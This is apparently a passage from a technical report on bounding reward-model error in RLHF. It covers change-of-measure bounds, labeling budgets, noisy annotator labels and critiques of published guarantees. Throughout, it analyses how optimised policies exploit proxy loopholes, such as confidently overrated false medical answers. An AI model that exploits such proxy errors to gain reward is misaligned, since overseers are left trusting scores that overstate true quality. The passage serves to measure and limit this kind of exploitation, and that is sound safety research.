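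Multilevel splitting, introduced in the previous section, uses a rising series of error thresholds instead. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) recommends spacing them so that each stage has the same probability of success. In the running example, errors above 6 have a probability of about one in a billion, which corresponds to nine stages with a one-in-ten chance of success each. With 1,000 labelled responses at each stage, the estimated probability would have a standard error of about 30% of its value. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves that an adaptive version, which sets its thresholds from the samples, is unbiased. The proof assumes the sampler can draw fresh responses from exactly the part of the reference where the error is above each threshold.

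### Tilting without knowing the error

All these methods need a label for every response they consider. A sampler that tries and rejects thousands of edits would use up the labeling budget on rejected responses, so in practice the developer has to tilt by something easier to obtain than the label.

The proxy score is the obvious substitute, since ordinary training already tilts by it. If ground truth and error are independent under the reference, tilting by exp(t × proxy score) has the same effect on the error as tilting by exp(tX), so the developer can put the measured mean errors straight into the integral. The substitute works badly if the two are negatively correlated. For example, if both have variance 1 and their correlation is −0.8, the mean error rises only a fifth as fast with t as it would under the correct tilt. A proxy-tilted policy at eight nats then has a mean error of 1.3,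 compared with 4 for the worst policy at the same distance.

The labels would miss harmful answers that receive ordinary proxy scores. This arguably doesn't matter if the developer only wants to predict the result of training against this proxy, because that training would not favour those answers either. But it does matter for the change-of-measure bound, which covers every policy within the budget.

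The other option is to train a second model on existing labels to predict the error, then tilt by its predictions. This finds more examples of known kinds of error, but it can make unknown kinds harder to find. Suppose the model exactly predicts the normally distributed errors in the running example but predicts zero error for a loophole it has never seen. Tilting with λ = 4 divides the loophole's probability by exp(8), or about 3,000, so a loophole that appeared once in 100,000 reference responses now appears once in 300 million.

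Mixing the two sources limits this damage. If half the responses come from the reference and half from the tilted policy, every response is at least half as likely as under the reference, so no importance weight exceeds 2. The developer still has little chance of finding the loophole with 10,000 labels, but the chance is about half what it would be when sampling only from the reference, instead of almost zero.

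### Labelling the optimised policy

After training, the developer can draw responses from the optimised policy, label them and average their errors. If errors lie between −10 and 10, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the true mean error is at most 0.24 above the average of 10,000 labels. About 600 labels are enough for a margin of 1. Neither number depends on K, because the sample comes from the same policy whose mean error is being bounded.

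This works because optimisation makes the errors it exploits more common. Finding a loophole that appears in the reference policy's responses with probability 0.00001 takes about 100,000 labels on those responses. If a policy with a KL divergence of one nat from the reference uses the loophole in 12% of its responses, 25 labels on that policy's responses have a 96% chance of including at least one example.

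Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a similar result for a fixed policy with bounded rewards and a clipped KL penalty. Their bound on the sampling error has one term for prompts and one for responses, and neither grows with the policy's distance from the reference. Labelling more responses to the same prompts reduces only the response term, so if every response takes the same effort, the bound is lowest with one response per prompt. If setting up a new prompt takes c times as much effort as producing another response, the best number of responses per prompt is c^(2/3). They derive this rule for compute, but the arithmetic is the same for people's time. If reading a long case file takes eight times as long as judging one answer to it, the rule gives four answers per file.

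Tang and colleagues also bound the mean error when the labels come from an earlier policy. The bound is the root-mean-square error under that policy multiplied by the root mean square of the density ratio. It needs no MGF, and the root-mean-square error is much easier to estimate. But in the running example the density-ratio factor is exp(K), so for the worst policy at eight nats this bound is 2,981, compared with 4 for the change-of-measure bound.

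Estimating the MGF is useful even though each on-policy measurement takes few resources because, as the first section explained, the developer needs a limit before training and may have many candidate policies. An on-policy measurement requires building the policy first and producing responses that might be harmful, and it covers only that policy. If training continues, the developer has to collect new responses, so comparing 100 checkpoints takes 100 sets.

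The two approaches can also be combined. In the running example, a policy with errors centred on 2 is two nats from the reference. Policies with errors centred on 4 and 6 are each two nats from the one before, although the last is 18 nats from the reference. The developer could therefore treat each policy as the reference for the next and label about 3,300 responses at each of the three starting points. Under the exp(K) law, a single 18-nat step would require 66 million labels. However, each new limit covers only policies close to the last one labelled, and each sample can still miss rare errors. Training also has to pause for labelling.

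*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* divided 40 responses per maths problem between the reference policy and later policies. Average accuracy was 37% when 8 responses came from the reference, 45% when 24 did and 42% when 32 did. These results suggest that taking nearly all the responses from one source is a poor choice. However, they measure training success rather than the quality of a guarantee, and the number of passes over the data and the starting point of training changed along with the split.

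### Choosing which responses to label

The developer may not want to label a simple random sample of the responses, whatever their source. If each response has a known, positive probability of selection, dividing its contribution by that probability keeps the estimated MGF unbiased. This correction isn't available for user complaints, because their selection probabilities are unknown. A harmful answer found by a deliberate search still gives a lower bound on Λ(λ), because the developer can use the model to calculate the answer's probability p under the reference. If the answer's error is t, Λ(λ) is at least λt + ln p.

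Most recent work on choosing which items to label aims to estimate an average, such as how often people prefer one model's answers. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on data that people had already labelled in full, so they could compare each estimate with the complete result. An automatic judge scored all the responses, and each method used human labels for only a quarter of them. The simplest use of the scores was to sort responses into ten bins and label the same fraction of each. Without the bins, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on three sets of preference data. With the bins, the best fixed linear correction based on the scores reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%.

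Labelling more responses where the judge seemed uncertain was riskier. It reduced the error for 13 of 19 question-answering systems and increased it for the other six, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. The method can fail when the judge is overconfident. For one system, the judge was almost certain that the answers in its top bin were good, so the method cut that bin from 25 labels to five, but people approved only 77% of those answers. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 cases.

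This failure is especially relevant to proxy error, because the developer is looking for confidently overrated answers. The best allocation for estimating an MGF gives each bin labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of exp(λX) within it. The developer doesn't know that standard deviation in advance, and a few large errors among high-scoring answers can dominate it.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) found that choosing which responses to label by estimated uncertainty can be less accurate than choosing at random, because some responses have extreme selection probabilities. It proposes a compromise between the two, based on how reliable the uncertainty estimates appear. Liu and colleagues adapted this method and found that it beat random selection for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat the simple ten-bin method for only four.

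Other methods update their choices as labels arrive. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) and *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) both build on estimators that remain unbiased when earlier labels influence later choices. But an unbiased estimate does not guarantee a valid confidence interval. When Liu and colleagues used a pilot sample to decide where to collect the remaining labels, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. For a guarantee about proxy error, the developer should fix the selection rule in advance or use a confidence bound designed for adaptive sampling.

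### Noisy labels and shared mistakes

All of this assumes the labels are correct. Liu and colleagues treat the result of labelling everything by hand as the right answer, so their comparisons show how to reproduce human judgements with less hand labelling, not whether those judgements are right.

Random mistakes make the limit on exploitation too high. Suppose each label equals the ground truth plus independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The measured error then has a log MGF of

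Λ(λ) + λ²s²/2.

The extra term is never negative, so a valid upper limit for the measured error also holds for the true error. Other independent noise with mean 0 has the same effect, by Jensen's inequality. But the limit can be much too loose. With s = 1 in the running example, it rises from 2 to 2.8 at two nats, and from 4 to 5.7 at eight nats.

Labelling each response several times reduces the noise. With four labels on each of 2,500 responses, the noise variance falls to a quarter and the two-nat limit to 2.2. At larger budgets, having fewer responses is a serious drawback, because ln N falls from 9.2 to 7.8. Repeated labels also let the developer estimate s, since two independent labels of the same response differ with variance 2s². The developer can then subtract λ²s²/2. Overestimating s would make the result too low, so this correction needs its own safety margin.

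Occasional labeling mistakes are worse than ordinary noise. If annotators enter 0 instead of 10 for one response in 1,000, the mistakes look just like a loophole worth 10 points and raise the one-nat limit to at least 2.2. Checking the largest measured errors by hand would remove many of these mistakes. But checking only large errors misses the responses whose wrong labels made the error look small, so it can make the estimate too low.

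The most serious labelling mistakes are those the proxy also makes. An annotator without medical training might give the false medical answer from the first section a 7, as the reward model did. The measured error would then be 0, when the true error is 5. Such mistakes are likely because reward models learn from human judgements, and the same people, or people with similar training, may provide the ground-truth labels.

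Suppose annotators make every error the proxy makes, but at half the size. The measured errors in the running example then have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the calculated limit at eight nats is 2 instead of 4. Collecting more responses or repeating labels would not reveal the mistake, as with the shared guideline in the fourth section.

Collecting labels on the optimised policy's answers doesn't solve this problem. If training finds answers that the reward model and the annotators overrate equally, those answers become more common while the measured error stays low.

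A developer needs a better source of ground truth, such as specialists who check a subset of the labels. The true error is the proxy score minus the annotator's label, plus the label minus the specialist's judgement. Each difference has its own log MGF and change-of-measure bound, and the sum of the two bounds limits the true error. But specialists are expensive, so the second sample is small. If they check 300 labels from the reference and find no mistakes, up to 1% of reference responses could still be mislabelled, according to the rule of three. A policy with a KL divergence of one nat from the reference could raise that to 36%.

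## Do published guarantees for language-model training estimate this term or assume it?

Published guarantees assume this term. Mroueh bounds how far the reward can rise and treats the constant describing the reward's tail as known. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, define a quantity much like the log MGF of the error but never estimate it for a real reward model. Tang and colleagues use a mean squared error that they say typically cannot be observed from preference labels. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) does give an estimator for a log MGF, but applies it to disagreements between reward models, not to measured proxy error.

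| Paper | What it limits | What it assumes | Source of the error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mroueh | Rise in mean reward | Sub-Gaussian reward under the reference | Further assumptions: a minimum overrating, or a maximum error |
| Aminian and colleagues | Shortfall from the best possible policy | Proxy and true rewards are percentiles between 0 and 1 | Taken as given |
| Tang and colleagues | Gap between measured and true objective | Rewards between 0 and 1, density ratio with a finite mean square | Taken as given |
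| *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* | Nothing; it derives a penalised reward | Calibrated uncertainty about each reward, normal by default | Disagreement between reward models |

### Limits on the reward

Several experiments had found that the average reward of an optimised model rises roughly in proportion to √K. To explain this, Mroueh showed that if the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference with constant σ, no policy within the budget can raise the mean reward by more than σ√(2K). This is the change-of-measure bound with the reward in place of the error.

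A second version covers sub-gamma rewards, which have somewhat heavier tails, and adds a term cK, where c is another constant. The Laplace distribution from the first section is sub-gamma with σ = 1 and c = 0.71, which gives a limit of 9.7 at eight nats, compared with an exact value of 7.6. A third version also uses the reward's tail under the optimised policy. It can be tighter, but it requires a second σ for a policy that does not exist before training.

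These results describe what optimisation can achieve, so a heavy tail is an advantage. Mroueh suggests choosing a reference model whose reward has a heavier tail, to raise the limit. A heavier tail in the proxy error, however, allows more exploitation.

A developer can't use the reward's σ for the error either, because disastrous answers with ordinary proxy scores, described in the sixth section, affect the error's tail but not the reward's. If one response in 100,000 is such an answer, with an error of 1,000, the mean error can reach about 740 at a KL divergence of eight nats, even if the proxy scores are standard normal and their mean can rise by at most 4.

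Mroueh has two results about the ground truth. The first concerns the policy obtained by tilting the reference by exp(λ × proxy score). Let G be the reference tilted by exp(λ × ground truth) instead. Then

rise in mean ground truth ≤ rise in mean proxy score − (1/λ) × (log MGF of the centred error under G, at λ).

Mroueh assumes that the subtracted term is at least δ × KL(G‖P) for some δ > 0. If both policies are K nats from the reference, the upper bound on the true gain becomes σ√(2K) − δK. As K grows, this bound rises and then falls, much as the ground truth does in experiments on overoptimisation. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.25, it peaks at 8 nats and returns to zero at 32 nats.

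The assumption puts a lower bound on a log MGF, but limiting exploitation requires an upper bound. Rearranged, the inequality gives a lower bound on the rise in the policy's mean error. In the first section's example, where ground truth and error are independent and normal, the proxy-tilted policy has a mean error of 2.8 at eight nats, but the inequality guarantees only that it is at least 1.4.

The second result covers best-of-n sampling and assumes that the error always lies between −ε and ε. Selection can then change the mean error by at most 2ε times the total variation distance between the two policies. For n = 16, the distance is at most 0.78, so if errors can be as large as 10, the limit is 15.6, more than the maximum error.

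Mroueh estimates neither σ nor δ, and the main text of the 2024 version reports no experiments. One theorem covers averages over a finite number of sampled rewards, but it also treats σ as known. Mroueh and Apoorva Nitsure published a later version in 2025. The √K bound still requires a sub-Gaussian reward in the version they presented at ICLR in 2026.

### Guarantees that use the squared error

As explained in the previous section, Tang and colleagues bound the mean error by multiplying the root-mean-square error by the root mean square of the density ratio. Aminian and colleagues also combine a typical error with a measure of how far the policy has moved.

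Tang and colleagues formally assume that the density ratio between the optimised policy's responses and the reward model's training data has a finite mean square, and that the mean squared error on the training data is bounded. The second assumption holds automatically because they also place all rewards between 0 and 1, so it doesn't show whether the error is small. Preference labels don't reveal the error's size either, because they record only which of two responses is better.

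Their bound is missing a value for the mean squared error, but other parts are easy to calculate. With a penalty strength of 0.1, log ratios clipped at 5, and 10,000 prompts with one response each, the sampling error is at most 0.06 with 95% confidence.

A developer with ground-truth labels could estimate the proxy's mean squared error. For best-of-n, Mroueh's list of divergences implies that the mean square of the density ratio is at most n²/(2n−1). If the proxy's root-mean-square error is 0.1, the limit on the mean error is 0.29 for best-of-16 and 0.71 for best-of-100. For best-of-1,000 it is 2.2, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten thousand labels are enough to evaluate this limit. If the mean squared error on those labels is 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 0.022 on the true value, and the limit on the mean error for best-of-16 rises from 0.29 to 0.43.

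Aminian and colleagues study a softer form of best-of-N. *Soft best-of-N* draws N responses from the reference and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). As λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-N. Their theorem limits the *regret*, the gap between the highest achievable true reward and the policy's mean true reward. It measures the proxy's quality by the *tilted error*,

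(1/λ) × ln E_P[exp(λX²)].

This is Λ(λ)/λ with the squared error in place of the error. It rises from the mean squared error when λ is near zero to the largest squared error as λ goes to infinity.

Aminian and colleagues replace each reward with its percentile among the reference model's responses to the same prompt, so no error can exceed 1 and the tilted error is always finite. But percentiles discard the rewards' magnitude, much as the limited rating scale in the fourth section does.

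In a workshop version of the paper, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) instead assumed that rewards lie between 0 and a known maximum, and said that a sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential assumption could replace this one. Neither condition alone guarantees that the tilted error is finite. For example, if the error X is standard normal, the mean of exp(λX²) is 1/√(1−2λ) when λ is below one half and infinite when λ is at least one half.

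The 2026 theorem states that the regret is at most

√(tilted error) × (√C₁ + √C₂) + 2√(½ ln(1 + (C₁ − 1)/N)) + (ln C₂)/λ,

where 1/C₁ is the probability that the reference produces a response with the highest proxy score, and 1/C₂ is the same probability for the true reward. Regret can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if the first term is well below 1. When C₁ and C₂ both equal C, that requires a tilted error below 1/(4C). Long responses each have a tiny probability, so C can be enormous.

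Aminian and colleagues calculate the bound for an artificial case with rewards of 0 or 1, N = 256 and C = 20 for both rewards. For proxies that are wrong 5%, 15% and 50% of the time, the lowest bounds over all λ are about 5.2, 7.0 and 9.3. The best-of-N bound is 9.3 in all three cases. They use these numbers to argue for a finite λ, but all are far above the maximum regret.

The proof first derives the bound with the ordinary mean squared error, then replaces that with the tilted error, which is at least as large. This step is unnecessary, and without it the best-of-N bound for the 5% proxy falls from 9.3 to 2.4. Softening then no longer improves the bound, because its only remaining effect is to add (ln C₂)/λ.

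The experiments by Aminian and colleagues are better evidence for softening than their bound is. They generated responses to prompts from a safety test set with the language model OLMo-2 1B, and converted proxy scores to percentiles using 256 responses per prompt. GPT-4o's harmlessness ratings on a three-point scale served as the ground truth. With a weak proxy, Beaver 7B, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and softening reduced the decline. The differences were small, with all normalised scores within a few hundredths of 0.5. They chose λ by trying a range of values, and suggest estimating the terms in their bounds as future work.

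One of their intermediate results gives a limit that a developer can calculate without ground truth. If proxy scores lie between 0 and 1, soft best-of-N multiplies the probability of any response by at most N/(1 + (N−1)exp(−λ)). For N = 256 and λ = 2, this limit is 7.2, compared with 256 for ordinary best-of-N. A loophole that appears in 1 in 100,000 of the reference model's responses would then appear in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses under soft best-of-N.

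### Disagreement between reward models

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* applies the log MGF to a different variable. The reward for a single response becomes a probability distribution that expresses uncertainty about its true value. One way to approximate this distribution is with an *ensemble*, a group of reward models trained for the same task. Training then uses the penalised reward

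−(1/λ) × ln(mean of exp(−λr) over the ensemble),

where r is each model's score. This follows from imagining an adversary who chooses the worst distribution of rewards but pays a KL penalty for departing from the original. For small λ the result is the average score, and for large λ it is the lowest score. Earlier work had proposed both of these as separate rules.

Suppose eight reward models score a response 7 and two score it 2. The average is 6, and with λ = 1 the plug-in estimate of the penalised reward is 3.6. Since ensembles usually have only three to ten members, the paper recommends a simpler formula by default, the average minus λ/2 times the variance, which gives 3.8 here. At λ = 4, the plug-in estimate is 2.4, but the simpler formula gives −2.9, which is lower than any model's score. The plug-in estimate is too high on average, for the reason given in the second section, so it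 is not cautious enough. The simpler formula depends on the variance, which has a relative error of about 71% when estimated from five models.

An ensemble doesn't replace ground-truth labels, because it doesn't penalise a response that every model overrates equally, such as the false medical answer from the first section. The paper notes that models in an ensemble can share failures and that the penalty is only as informative as the uncertainty estimate. It presents no experiment and no theorem that limits the loss of ground truth. A developer could treat the penalised reward as a new proxy, perhaps a better one, but would still need labels to estimate the Λ of its error.

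### Log MGFs that training algorithms do estimate

Some training algorithms estimate the log MGF of the reward well from a handful of responses. Eight responses per maths problem were enough for A*-PO, the algorithm by Brantley and colleagues in the previous section, because the reward is 0 or 1 and λ is only 2. Suppose the reference solves a problem half the time. The true value of Λ(2)/2 is 0.72, and estimates from eight responses average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the reference solves the problem once in 100 attempts, 92% of eight-response samples contain no correct answer and give an estimate of 0. The error is small because the true value is 0.03. At λ = 1,000, the same samples would still give 0, but the true value of Λ(1,000)/1,000 would be 0.995.

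Aminian and colleagues' proofs use a theorem by Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, which shows that the tilted policy's KL divergence from soft best-of-N is at most ln(1 + (D − 1)/N), where D is the mean square of the tilted policy's density ratio. For any reward of 0 or 1 with λ = 2, D is at most 2.4, so eight responses are enough to guarantee a divergence below 0.16 nats. For the proxy error in the running example at eight nats, D is 8.9 million, so the same guarantee requires about 51 million responses.

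A program can also check the answer to a maths problem, whereas measuring each proxy error requires a ground-truth label. A poor estimate of the reward's log MGF gives the algorithm a poor training target, which may slow learning or lower test accuracy, but the developer can measure these effects and draw more responses. If the developer underestimates the log MGF of the proxy error, the stated limit on exploitation is false, even though training may proceed normally and the proxy score may rise as expected.

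### Explanation or certificate

Arguably, these theorems were never meant to certify particular models. Mroueh describes the work as explaining scaling laws, and explaining why gains grow no faster than √K requires only the shape of the tail, not a value for σ. The theorem also implies, and we can test without knowing σ, that quadrupling the budget can at most double the limit. Measured rewards that kept rising in proportion to K over a wide range would be evidence against a sub-Gaussian reward.

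However, a bound with an unknown σ doesn't rule out any amount of exploitation. If a policy eight nats from the reference had a mean error of 12, any σ of at least 3 would satisfy the sub-Gaussian formula. A developer who cites the formula before training without justifying a value for σ has therefore set no limit on the error. This objection doesn't affect the explanation of scaling, but it means the same theorem can't serve as a safety guarantee without a justified σ.

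The papers sometimes blur this distinction. Aminian and colleagues call their lower bounds on regret a "safety guarantee" that quantifies the worst case, but a lower bound is the least that a policy must lose, so it can't limit the worst case.

### What a paper would have to report

For readers to evaluate a change-of-measure bound on a real system, a paper would have to report:

1. **The KL divergence.** This means KL(Q‖P) per response, averaged over prompts and calculated without clipping. Suppose a policy uses the loophole in 12% of responses and is one nat from the reference. Clipping log ratios at 5 would make its measured divergence 0.49. For best-of-n, the formula that Beirami and colleagues proved to be an upper bound is safe to use, and they also propose a closer estimate.
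2. **The labels.** Readers need the number of prompts, the number of responses per prompt, the policy that produced them, the rule for selecting them and the reliability of the judges. They also need to know whether the prompts match those in deployment. If a topic makes up 1% of labelled prompts but 10% of deployed ones, the bound by Tang and colleagues grows by a factor of up to 1.35.
3. **The assumption about the unseen tail.** This could be a maximum error, a value for σ or a limit on the mean of exp(2λX), with a reason to believe it that does not come from the same labels.
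4. **An upper confidence bound on Λ(λ).** The authors should choose the values of λ in advance and publish the largest observed errors, so that readers can check them against the assumption.
5. **The resulting limit in the proxy's own units.** It should appear beside the limit that follows from the scale alone, and beside the mean error measured on the optimised policy.

In the running example with a known maximum error of 10, a paper would report a divergence budget of two nats, 10,000 independent labels on the reference policy and an upper limit of 3.8 on the optimised policy's mean error. The maximum error alone gives a limit of 10. If no error is below −10 either, another 600 labels on the optimised policy would measure its mean error to within 1. A measurement of 5 or more would be strong evidence that the reported divergence, the labels or the assumed maximum was wrong.
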